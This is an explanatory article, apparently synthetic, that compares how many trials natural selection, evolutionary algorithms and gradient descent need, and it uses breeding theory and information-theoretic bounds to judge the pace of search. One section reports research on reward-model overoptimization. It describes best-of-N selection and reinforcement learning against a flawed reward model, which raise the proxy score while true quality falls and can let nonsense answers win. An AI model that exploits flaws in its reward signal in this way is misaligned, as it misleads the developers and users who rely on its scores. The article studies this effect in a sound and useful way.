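# How many trials search needs: natural selection, evolutionary computation and gradient descent compared, and what this implies for the pace of AI

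## Trials, generations and selection: how the speed of a search is measured

In computer science and evolutionary biology, a search is a process that finds a capable design by trying candidates and keeping what works. Natural selection shaped eyes and wings this way. Evolutionary algorithms, which are computer programs that imitate breeding, do the same for schedules or circuit layouts. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all current artificial intelligence, does it for the inner settings of a neural network. Each process repeats a cycle of producing candidates, scoring them, and using the scores to build the next candidates. One evaluation of one candidate is a *trial*, and one full round of the cycle is a *generation*. The processes differ enormously in how many trials they need, and much of the difference comes from what information a single trial provides.

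### Three processes, step by step

In natural selection the candidates are organisms. Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes produce them, their environment affects how many offspring they leave, and those offspring make up the next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes Darwin's process as a cycle and lists variation, inheritance and reproduction among its conditions. The process needs variation so that candidates differ, and inheritance so that a success in one round carries over to the next. Each trial is a whole life, which takes the time the organism needs to grow up and all the food it eats. The trial yields only a number of offspring, which depends heavily on luck and doesn't show which genes helped.

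An evolutionary algorithm runs the same cycle inside a computer. The simplest version, the (1+1) EA, keeps one parent. In each round it copies the parent with a few random changes, scores the copy, and replaces the parent if the copy does at least as well. The candidate can be anything a computer can score. Each trial is one run of the scoring program, which returns a single number. A run may take a microsecond for a string of digits and hours for an elaborate simulation.

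Gradient descent works on designs made of adjustable numbers, typically neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes on a result. The stored numbers are the network's *parameters*, and a large language model has billions of them. The search keeps one candidate, the current setting of all the parameters. To score it, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, such as passages of text whose next word it must predict, and computes the average error, or loss. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, a list of slopes that show how the loss would change with each parameter. Finally, it adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One such step is both a trial and a generation. It takes a few times as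 much computation as scoring alone and produces a slope for every parameter, whereas an evolutionary algorithm would get one number for the whole network.

The kinship between these processes is close enough to write down as a formula. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from a bookkeeping identity of evolutionary biology and derives a common form for one step of change:

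Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here θ is the traits or parameters (the average of a population, or the values of a single candidate). The force f is usually the slope of performance, M rescales the step in each direction, b includes momentum and similar shifts, and ξ is random noise. For natural selection on one trait, M is the variance of that trait in the population and f is the slope of the best-fitting line of relative fitness against the trait. If running speed has a variance of 4 and each extra unit of speed raises relative fitness by 0.05, selection moves the average by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 units in a generation, provided offspring match their parents. In plain gradient descent, f is the slope at one point and M is a fixed step size.

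Frank presents the formula as a way of partitioning change, not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot be used to predict speed. It does show that the processes differ in how they obtain the slope. In a population, many individuals with different trait values must live out their lives before their differing success produces a slope. Gradient descent calculates the slope from a single candidate. Frank places the various methods on a spectrum between these extremes. Training on random batches of examples is somewhat towards the population end, because it averages over a sample of slopes.

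### A hidden string of 100 digits

We can quantify the difference with a toy problem in which a searcher must find a hidden string of 100 binary digits. The searcher may propose any string and learns how many of its digits are correct. There are 2^100 possible strings, about 1.27 × 10^30. A *bit* is the information that halves the number of remaining possibilities, so finding the string takes 100 bits.

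| Method | What it uses from each trial | Expected trials |
|---|---|---|
| Blind search with random strings | whether the whole string is right | about 1.27 × 10^30 |
| One parent, one child, each digit flips with probability 1/100 | whether the child is at least as good | about 1,070 |
| One parent, one child, exactly one random digit flips | whether the child is at least as good | about 450 |
| Digits flipped in turn | whether the flip helped | at most 101 |
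| Random strings, then one joint calculation | the exact scores | roughly 30 |
| Direction of improvement for every digit | 100 bits | 1, then the answer |

Blind search doesn't use earlier results. At a billion trials a second, it would take about 40 trillion years to find the target, and never repeating a string would only halve that time. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) explains that no method can do better than this if partly correct strings earn no score.

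The evolutionary algorithm needs fewer trials because it keeps partial successes. It rejects any child that scores lower than its parent, so gains accumulate and the search can correct the digits more or less one by one. If k of the n digits are still wrong, the probability that a child improves on its parent by flipping exactly one wrong digit and nothing else is at least k/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. With 50 digits wrong, as in a typical random starting string, the chance of improvement is at least 18% per trial. With one digit wrong it is 0.37%, so the last digit takes about 270 trials, a quarter of the whole search.

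Adding up the waiting times from 50 wrong digits down to one gives an upper limit of 1,223 trials. The true figure is lower because some children that flip several digits are improvements too. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, proved a much sharper result, which Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, state as

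e·n·ln n − 1.8925·n + (e/2)·ln n + 0.598,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. For n = 100 the terms come to 1,252 − 189 + 6 + 0.6, or about 1,070. Single runs scatter widely around this average. The limiting distribution that Hwang and colleagues derive implies a standard deviation of roughly 350 trials, most of it due to luck with the last few digits.

Many of the remaining trials are wasted. Over a third of the children are exact copies of the parent, because no digit flipped, and others break as many digits as they fix. Flipping exactly one random digit per trial avoids both problems and reduces the expected total to 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50), or about 450. On harder problems, however, an algorithm that can flip any number of digits may escape a dead end that no single flip can. Random single flips also retest digits that the search has already settled. Going through the digits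 in turn and keeping each flip that helps finishes within 101 trials, and every comparison yields a full bit of information. By the same measure, the one-parent, one-child algorithm gathers its 100 bits at less than a tenth of a bit per trial.

None of these comparisons uses the size of the score. A count between 0 and 100 can take 101 values and carries at most 6.7 bits, so no method can find the string in fewer than about 15 trials on average. Doerr reports that about 2n/log₂n random strings, all chosen before any score is known, are very likely to identify the hidden one. That result holds for long strings; at 100 digits the formula gives about 30. The searcher must then work out which string fits all the scores. For random strings this may take impractically long, although mathematicians have constructed special sets of strings that make it fast.

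A method that receives the slope, or direction of improvement, for every digit needs only one trial to find the answer, because it can then change all the digits accordingly. A single total score would be just as informative if the digits were worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, instead of one point each, since it would reveal exactly which digits were right. The number of trials saved therefore depends on how much information each trial returns and how much of it the method uses. In real networks, a slope holds only near the point where the program calculated it, so gradient descent has to take many small steps.

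### Five measures of speed

Researchers call a search's improvement per trial, or per training example, its *sample efficiency*. A sample-efficient search is not always fast, because speed can be measured in at least five ways: by the number of trials (candidates evaluated), generations (rounds that build on one another), training examples (pieces of data) or arithmetic operations (compute), or by elapsed time. Trials and training examples are different counts, because gradient descent may score one candidate on thousands of texts and may go over the same texts many times.

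A search makes more trials than it has generations when it tries several candidates per round. The number of candidates per round is the search's *width*, the number of successive rounds is its *depth*, and the product of the two is the number of trials. In the string problem, for example, the parent could have 50 children per round, with the best of them taking over. *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, Ye and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of this search on long strings. Fifty children per round used about twice as many trials as one child per round, and so needed only about a twenty-fifth of the rounds. The wider search is therefore slower on a single processor but far faster on 50, which can test all the children at once.

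Making many children per round wastes trials mainly in the early part of the search. On strings of 3,000 digits with about 1,700 correct, Doerr and colleagues found that the 50-child version used about 20 trials for each improvement and a two-child version used 2.6. Improvements are easy to find at that stage, and most of the 50 children duplicate each other's success. Near the end almost every child fails, so making 50 at once wastes few trials. To correct the last digit of the 100-digit string, a search with one child per round needs about 270 rounds on average, or 270 trials, while a search with 50 children needs about six rounds and 296 trials.

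Extra width stops paying at some point. Benjamin Doerr, Gießen and colleagues (2017), in *The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate*, cite a proof that, with λ children per round, the number of rounds grows in proportion to

n·ln n/λ + n·ln ln λ/ln λ.

The first term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of children, λ, but the second shrinks much more slowly. Raising λ from a thousand to a million cuts it by only about a third. Producing more children per generation can therefore only partly replace running more generations.

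The number of trials and the amount of compute can differ even more. Suppose a search has to find the largest circle of people who all know each other in a group of 100, and each trial tests whether a proposed circle qualifies. The search can test all 4,950 pairs, work out the answer from the results, and propose it as trial 4,951. The problem is easy when measured in trials, but as Doerr points out, working out the answer from the results may take exponential time.

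In neural network training, the measures of speed that most often conflict are data used and elapsed time. In an early example, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained networks to play Atari video games with an evolution strategy, which adds random noise to the parameters and moves them towards the noise that scored better. The method needed 3 to 10 times as much play to match a gradient-based method of the time on most games, but about the same amount of compute, because each trial took less compute. Its runs took an hour, while the published gradient-based results had taken a day, because the processors had to exchange only one number per trial and the method could use more than a thousand of them at once.

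In language model training, the number of texts in a batch corresponds to width. *Power Lines* (2025) estimates that a run takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and treats elapsed time as proportional to compute divided by batch size. Doubling the batch then halves the time, as long as the model still learns as much from each token. Above a critical batch size, it learns less from each. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) located this threshold by resuming training from saved states of partly trained models at several batch sizes and finding the largest batch whose loss matched that of the smaller ones. The threshold starts near zero, rises quickly and levels off at around 4,096 documents in models of both one billion and seven billion parameters. By starting with small batches and enlarging them as the threshold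 rose, they trained a one-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps and ended with a slightly lower loss.

That trade-off assumes a steady supply of fresh text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters repeatedly on the same billion tokens. With 512 sequences per batch, the lowest loss was 3.124, after 8 passes through the data. With 64 per batch, it was 2.977, after 20 passes. The small batches got more out of the same text, but they took 2.5 times the compute and twenty times as many successive steps, about 76,000 against 3,800. Extrapolating from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, Min estimates that training a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens to near the best stopping point could take more than 20 years. That is a long extrapolation, but the obstacle it describes is the number of successive steps, and adding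 more processors to enlarge the batch would give up part of the gain.

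## What stronger selection buys, in one round and over many

Extra width also allows stricter selection. A breeder who needs ten parents can take the best ten of 20 animals or the best ten of 1,000. *Selection pressure*, the effect of a candidate's score on its share of the next generation, is much higher in the second case, and so is the immediate gain. But the gain grows far more slowly than the number of candidates, and keeping very few reduces what later rounds can achieve.

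### The breeder's equation

Breeders measure the strength of selection by its *intensity*: how far the average of the selected candidates lies above the average of all, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures spread. When a trait follows the bell curve, about two-thirds of individuals lie within one standard deviation of the average. The breeder's equation predicts the result of one round:

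R = i × h² × σ

The response, R, is the offspring's average minus the average of their parents' whole generation. The intensity is i, and σ is the trait's standard deviation. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' superiority that their offspring inherit on average. Suppose chickens weigh 2.0 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 kg and a heritability of 0.4. The heaviest 10% average 2.35 kg, and their offspring will average about 2.14 kg.

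The offspring are less extreme than their parents because weight is an imperfect guide to the genes a parent passes on. Some of the heaviest chickens were heavy because of good food rather than good genes. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains that the offspring of exceptional parents are generally less exceptional themselves. The equation is reliable for a single generation if many genes each have a small effect, but over many generations selection changes the variation it depends on.

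*Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023) tabulates selection intensity for different shares of the population kept. Keeping the best half halves the possibilities, so it uses one bit of selection.

| Share kept | Bits of selection | Intensity | Intensity per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.76 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 2.67 | 0.40 |

A breeder who keeps the best 1% of animals as parents must raise 50 times as many animals per parent as one who keeps the best half, and gets 3.3 times the response to selection.

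### The best of N

The most extreme selection keeps only the best of N random candidates. If their scores follow a bell curve, the share of candidates more than x standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2). The winner's score will be near the level that only one candidate in N exceeds, so e^(−x²/2) is about 1/N, and x is about √(2 ln N).

A short proof shows that this is a strict upper limit on the winner's average score. For any positive number t, e^(t × the highest score) cannot exceed the sum of e^(t × score) over all N candidates. Each term of that sum averages e^(t²/2), so the sum averages N·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the highest score averages at most (ln N)/t + t/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

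The true averages are somewhat lower. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴ for the average best of N candidates, in standard deviations above the mean, for N up to 100 million. The best of 10 candidates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, and the best of a million averages 4.87, so going from a thousand trials to a million adds only 1.6 standard deviations.

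Developers use the same procedure with language models, under the name best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The usual measure of how strongly this selects is

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. Rank all possible answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Selection makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of N·u^(N−1), and the divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning answers. For N = 1,000 it comes to 5.9, or 8.5 bits.

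Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N rises. The formula is accurate when the same answer rarely turns up twice. They also showed that the best of N answers beats a fresh answer from the same model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, so a 99% win rate takes at least 99 candidates.

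If scores follow a bell curve, a cleverer rule for choosing can get only slightly more than best-of-1,000 does from the same amount of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, for such scores, no rule with divergence K can raise the average by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-1,000 that ceiling is 3.44, and the method already reaches 3.24. The diminishing returns thus come from the rarity of very high scores in a bell curve. Doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence, which means going from 1,000 candidates to about 50 billion.

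### One round of 1,000 or ten rounds of 100

Suppose a search is limited to 1,000 trials. If it runs them all at once, the best candidate is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. It can instead test 100 candidates, breed 100 new ones from the best ten, and repeat this for ten rounds in all. Keeping ten out of 100 gives an intensity of about 1.73, slightly less than keeping the same fraction of a very large population. If offspring inherit all of their parents' advantage and vary as much as the first generation did, ten rounds raise the average by about 17 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, fewer than one random candidate in 10^66 would be that good.

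This comparison changes little if the trait is only partly heritable. In Walsh's example, a breeder keeps the top 5% each generation and the heritability is 0.25. The average then rises by half a standard deviation per generation, or five standard deviations in ten generations. At the same heritability, ten rounds of 100 would raise the average by 4.3 standard deviations instead of 17. The offspring of the single-round winner would be 0.8 standard deviations above average, so the repeated search is still about five times as good. Computer programs copy perfectly, so a program's score is fully heritable if the test always gives the same program the same score.

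The other condition, fresh variation in every round, determines which method does better. If each new hundred were exact copies of the best ten, later rounds could only pick out the best of the original hundred. That candidate averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is lower than the average for the best of 1,000 tested at once.

Sexual reproduction restores part of the variation. The ten chosen parents are similar, with only about 17% of the original variance (the square of the standard deviation), but their offspring still differ because each gets a random half of each parent's genes. In the standard model, with many genes of small effect, this reshuffling supplies half the original variance every round. Under Bulmer's equation, as given by Walsh, the variance soon settles at about 55% of its starting value. Ten rounds then yield about 13 standard deviations. With only ten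 parents, chance also removes about 5% of the remaining genetic variation each round, which lowers the total to roughly 12, almost four times the single-round result.

*Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection* reports simulations of livestock breeding. When reshuffling rates were low, the genetic variance ran out completely and progress levelled off sooner. Higher rates increased the response to selection and slowed the loss of variance.

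Selection over many generations has moved real animals well beyond what a single round could find. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites a review of mouse and fruit fly experiments in which progress typically lasted 20 to 30 generations. By then, strains bred for high and low values were 10 to 20 standard deviations apart. If both directions contributed equally, each strain had moved 5 to 10 standard deviations from the starting average. On a bell curve, one animal in 3.5 million is at least 5 standard deviations above average, and about one in 10^23 is at least 10 above.

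### How many to keep

Choosing fewer parents raises the intensity of selection but uses up variation faster. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated the effect for a population that gets no new mutations. N parents carry 2N copies of each gene, and random sampling of those copies removes a fraction 1/(2N) of the variation per generation. Each generation's gain is therefore smaller than the last by that fraction, and the gains add up to 2N times the first one. Half of the progress comes within about 1.4N generations. These results hold when selection on each gene is weak and the genes' effects add up.

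Since the first gain is proportional to the intensity i, the final limit depends on N × i. A breeder who measures 100 animals and keeps ten has N × i = 10 × 1.76, or 17.6. Keeping 50 gives 50 × 0.80, or 40, the highest value possible. The stricter breeder advances more than twice as fast at first but makes less than half the total advance. By Robertson's formulas, the gentler programme takes the lead only after about 50 generations. He also noted that the optimum is very flat in large populations, where keeping somewhat fewer than half lowers the limit only slightly. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, reached the related conclusion that selection is most efficient per bit when it acts weakly on each gene.

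Experiments roughly agree with Robertson about the size of the total response. In CSHL Press' *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait*, results from a range of selection experiments after 50 generations lie just below his prediction, because selection, like chance, removes variation. Small populations can also keep responding to selection for longer than one might expect. *An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* describes mice whose shin bones kept lengthening over the generations, with only 14 to 16 breeding pairs in each. At generation 17 they were still far from the limit, which was expected at around generation 90.

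The best proportion to keep is harder to confirm. *Optimum selection intensities in artificial selection programmes* (Frankham, 1977) used data on fruit flies bred for more bristles over 50 generations, keeping 10%, 20% or 40% of them. Among lines with 100 flies scored per generation, those that kept 20% were ahead at generation 12, and those that kept 40% were ahead from generation 25 onwards. Theory predicts that this reversal should happen much later. But with 200 flies per generation, the lines that kept only 10% led at every check. Replicate lines differed widely, so chance may explain some of these results. Frankham thought the most likely reason for the early reversal was that strict selection leaves fewer families contributing, so variation is lost faster than the theory assumed.

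Computer simulations avoid that scatter. In *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised*, the breeding program penalized choosing closely related parents. Cutting the penalty to a tenth of its best value raised short-term progress by at most 5% and reduced the long-term rate to 62%. A penalty 100 times too high reduced the long-term rate to 34%, because the program then hardly selected for the trait.

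### Lucky scores and flawed scores

A strict search also favours candidates that were lucky in their test. If random measurement error varies as much as true quality does, the winner among 1,000 candidates scores, on average, 4.6 standard deviations of true quality above the mean, but only half of that lead is real. An error-free test of just 56 candidates would give the same true advantage of 2.3 standard deviations. Testing 250 candidates four times each and averaging the results takes the same 1,000 trials and raises the true advantage to 2.5.

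*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for this kind of error. The fraction of a winner's apparent advantage that is real equals the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the scores. This ratio plays the same role as heritability in the breeder's equation. As long as the errors are independent of quality and follow a bell curve, stronger selection still finds better candidates, although their true quality is lower than their scores.

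A score with systematic flaws is more dangerous, because strong selection can make the result worse. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is nonsense that a reward model scores 6 standard deviations above the mean. A sample of ten answers will almost never include one of these, but a sample of 60,000 almost always will, and the nonsense will get the highest score.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect using GPT-3-era models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then selected answers with the small models and scored them with the large one. As N grew, the true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell. It followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence, α is the initial rate of gain and β is how quickly that rate declines as d grows. They fitted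 the formula on N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Simple bell-curve noise alone could not have caused the fall.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself over many successive steps to raise its score. The true score again peaked and then declined. The trained models moved much further from the original than best-of-N did for the same gain, but they reached a higher peak. Repeated rounds could thus gain more from a flawed score, but too much optimisation still did harm.

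Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the reward model helped, but they did not find a simple formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues have since supplied one. A set of M comparisons between pairs of answers contains at most 2M different answers. Even someone who used the data perfectly could do no better than pick the best of those 2M, so the best-of-N limit applies to the data as well. The possible gain grows as the square root of ln M or of the divergence K, whichever is smaller. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations, even if every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt.

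To test the formula, they used a judge with 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true score. With the smallest model, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 57% for M itself. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, but the square root fit better for the larger models. The pattern also held, with a slightly weaker fit, when random noise had changed a third of the verdicts. The judge was again a model rather than people, and the tests covered only ways of selecting among finished answers, not further training. Within those limits, the result implies that K should grow in step with ln M. Since K is close to ln N in best-of-N sampling, the number of candidates can rise roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

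## How much information natural selection gains per generation

A sexually reproducing population under weak selection on many genes can gain far more than one bit of information per generation across its whole genome. For decades, biologists usually put the gain at about one bit, however large the population, but that holds for very strong selection on a single gene. People discussing AI later cited the one-bit figure as a sign that evolution is a slow and limited search.

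### The one-bit limit

The limit goes back to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who asked in 1957 how fast one version of a gene can replace another. An essay in Inference gives the example of a species whose members each have at most ten successful offspring. A new mutation starts with one carrier, and the number of carriers can grow at most tenfold per generation, so the mutation needs at least four generations to take over a population of 10,000.

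Haldane calculated how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one version of a gene with a better one. Suppose a fraction p of the population carries the better version, and lacking it raises the risk of death by s. In each generation, about s(1 − p) of the population dies from lacking it, and p rises by about s·p(1 − p). As a fraction of the population, the deaths required for a small rise in p are therefore 1/p times that rise. Starting from a share p₀, total deaths over all generations are ln(1/p₀) times the population, or 9.2 times the population if one in 10,000 carries the better version at first. The total doesn't depend on s, because a smaller advantage means fewer deaths per generation but more generations. For animals, which have two copies of each gene, Haldane took about 30 times the population as typical, and estimated that a species replaces one gene every 300 generations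 or so.

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated how much information the genome gains through selection. Without selection, a gene version carried by one individual in 1,024 has one chance in 1,024 of spreading to the whole population by luck. If selection makes that certain, the genome gains 10 bits. If every couple has four children and only two survive, a version can at most double its share per generation, so gaining those 10 bits takes at least ten generations.

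Robert Worden extended the limit to whole organisms in 1995. His postscript to that work, *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022), restates the result that if a pair has b offspring on average, the species gains at most about log₂(b/2) bits per generation in the long run. Four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. Worden counts only information that shows in bodies and behaviour. A species that goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit, as does one that halves the spread of its body weights. He meant his proof to cover sexual reproduction, but concedes that it was not rigorous. The essay *No Speed Limit For Evolution* objects that he neglected both recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes) and competition among sperm, which can change gene frequencies without any organism dying.

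### Why recombination helps

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999 with a deliberately crude model. In the model, a genome is a string of G digits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good digits. The population doubles in each generation and the fitter half survives. The population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, and on the order of √G bits if parents mix their genomes.

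In a population of random genomes with 10,000 digits each, the average genome has 5,000 good digits, with a standard deviation of 50. Keeping the better half raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 digits. This first gain is the same with or without recombination.

Over the next rounds, survivors that only copy themselves run out of variation, and further progress has to wait for new mutations. Two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals also compete, because no descendant can inherit both.

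Recombination restores part of the variation each generation, as it does in animal breeding. It doesn't lower the average score, because a child's expected score is the average of its parents' scores. In this model the variance settles at about 61% of its starting value, and the population gains about 31 good digits per generation. The gain shrinks as bad digits become rare, and a large population corrects all of them in roughly 250 generations.

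Recombination reduces the number of rounds here, but not the number of trials. With 2,000 parents and 4,000 children per round, the search uses about a million trials. The one-parent, one-child algorithm needs only about 230,000 for a string of this length, but it has to run them one after another. A population that recombines can therefore reduce the number of rounds by running more trials in parallel, to a greater extent than a population of clones can.

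MacKay's good digits are not the same as bits of information, since a random genome already has half its digits right. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, gives a suitable conversion. If each of G digits is right with probability p, and p is close to one half, the genome holds about

2.9 × G × (p − ½)² bits.

The first round's gain of 40 digits raises p to 0.504, which adds only about half a bit of information. After ten rounds the population has gained about 320 digits, which amount to 30 bits. By the end it has 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation. The gain per generation is therefore within the one-bit limit in the first round but soon exceeds it.

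### Worden's reply

Worden mainly objects that fitness doesn't add up in this way. In MacKay's model, exchanging any good digit for any other leaves fitness unchanged, whereas a protein works only if its whole sequence folds into the right shape. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so its effectiveness is more like a product than a sum. Organs such as the eye need many parts that fit together. The model also has only G + 1 levels of fitness, so vast numbers of different bodies would have to be equally fit. Worden adds that good versions of genes are rare and take time to arise, and that MacKay never defined the information expressed in the body.

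MacKay objected that in Worden's model, an individual's genes determine its chance of having children, regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this objection a red herring. But competition does matter to MacKay's mechanism, because a fixed share of the population survives no matter how fit the average individual becomes.

The objection about proteins is strong if each digit stands for a single letter of DNA, but weaker for traits such as body weight, which depend on many genes with small effects. Recombination also doesn't need strictly additive fitness. Two genes that each raise fitness by 1% together raise it by 2% if their effects add and by 2.01% if they multiply. Worden's argument applies fully only where one fault stops the whole from working. Recombination can even do harm in such cases by breaking up combinations of genes that work.

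Worden illustrates how slow evolution must be with an innovation, such as a new sense organ, that takes 40 bits of information and raises fitness by 20%. Chance would almost never produce all 40 bits at once, so he divides the process into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2%. A 4-bit improvement starts in one individual in 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. Ten stages therefore take about 1,300 generations, which is a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden sees no way for sex to make the improvements spread faster.

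But the calculation assumes that each stage begins only after the previous one ends. If the improvements are useful independently, a recombining population can spread them all at the same time. With 100 such improvements, Worden's way of counting gives 400 bits in 130 generations, or about three bits per generation. Individuals would differ in fitness by only about 10%, so four offspring per pair would be more than enough. The rate is therefore about three times Worden's limit for four offspring, which is one bit per generation.

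### A bound for whole populations

Hledík and colleagues settled much of the dispute with a definition of information that applies to any population and a proof of how fast it can grow. Imagine evolution starting over many times from the same conditions, with selection and without it. An outcome u has probability ψ(u) with selection and φ(u) without. The information is

D = Σ ψ(u) × log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)),

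summed over all outcomes. This is the same kind of divergence that measures how far best-of-N sampling moves a language model's answers. If selection dictates the DNA letter at n positions, with four letters to choose from, and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits. It can also spread a single bit over many positions by making the better letter slightly more likely at each.

The outcome can be the frequencies of all genomes in the population, the genome of one random member, or that member's traits. D is largest for the population and smallest for the traits, so a limit on the first also limits the others. That meets Worden's demand for a measure that covers bodies as well as genes. The limit is

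ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩.

ΔD is the information gained in one generation, and N is the number of individuals. The number of parents that selection picks for each offspring is k, which is one for clones and two for sexual reproduction. C is the cost of selection, a measure of how much fitness varies, and the angle brackets denote its average over the states the population might be in. For a given population,

C = Σ x × w × log₂ w,

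where x is the share of the population with a particular genome and w is that genome's relative fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring divided by the average. If half the population has all the offspring, its relative fitness is 2 and C is one bit. If half has 5% more offspring than average and half has 5% fewer, C is only 0.0018 bits. In a sexual population of 10,000, even that small variation allows a gain of up to 36 bits per generation.

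The proof treats reproduction as kN separate draws of a parent to fill the next generation. Selection biases each draw by C bits. The sum of these biases is the total influence of selection in that generation, and the population can't gain more information than that.

This also explains the older limit. C can't exceed the logarithm of the highest relative fitness. If pairs have b offspring and two survive on average, a genome whose offspring all survive has a relative fitness of b/2, so C is at most log₂(b/2), which is Worden's formula. It limits the bias of one draw, and the limit for the population is kN times higher.

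### One bit per unit of cost, or N

How close a population comes to the higher ceiling depends on how strongly selection acts on each gene. Suppose one of 100 clones carries a new gene version. By luck alone, the version has a 1% chance of taking over. In the extreme case, only the carrier can reproduce, and the version takes over in one generation. The gain is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and the cost C is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of cost. Selection has biased 100 draws, but they all return the same parent, so 99 of them add nothing.

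If the carriers have an advantage of just 1%, the chance of takeover rises to about 2.3%, which amounts to 0.0089 bits. The total cost over all generations is about 0.000093, so the population gains about 95 bits per unit of cost, close to the maximum of N = 100. The gene's frequency moves up and down mostly by chance, and selection only shifts the odds of takeover. When selection is stronger, much of the cost comes from making the winning gene spread faster, which doesn't change which gene wins.

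Weak selection gains only 0.0089 bits from one such gene, so it must act on many genes to achieve much. Ten thousand of them would yield 89 bits at a total cost of less than one unit. Hledík and colleagues consider a hypothetical population with two selected parents per child, an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits per generation. The bound allows this population to gain up to 600 bits per generation, which could specify 10% of the human genome in a million generations. They think it unlikely that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and costly, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

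### Keeping information against mutation

A population may gain no information for thousands of generations and still lose offspring to selection, because mutation keeps damaging the information it already has. According to the older theory, a genome can maintain information at no more than about 1/μ positions, where μ is the mutation rate per position. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described how, beyond a certain sequence length, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

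Hledík and colleagues found that this limit, too, depends on the strength of selection. If selection removes every harmful mutation as soon as it appears, the population keeps about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost per generation. With weak selection on each position it can keep up to

N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)).

Nobody has yet proved a general maximum for keeping information, comparable to the one for gaining it.

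They tested the weak-selection formula in a simulation of 40 individuals with 1,000 gene positions. Each position had a good and a bad version, and each good version raised fitness by 1%. Children inherited each position at random from either parent, and each position had a 0.0005 chance of mutating. The population began with about 500 good versions per individual, and the number rose until gains and losses balanced. Over the next 200,000 generations, the population held 88 bits of information on average, and maintaining it required only 0.0012 bits per generation.

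Each position held only about 0.088 bits, which corresponds to carrying the good version roughly two-thirds of the time, but together the positions shifted the trait far beyond what chance would produce. The population kept about 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 the formula predicts, whereas strict removal of every mutation would keep about 1,400. In further simulations with 10,000 positions, populations without recombination kept less information at every level of cost. Very strong selection removed most of the benefit of recombination because it left too little variation to mix.

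Watkins had earlier approached the same question with a thought experiment. Alice is in prison and can communicate with Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies may reproduce over many generations, then releases them, and Bob catches one and reads her message from its genome. The length of the longest message she can send reliably measures how much information selection can put into a genome and keep there.

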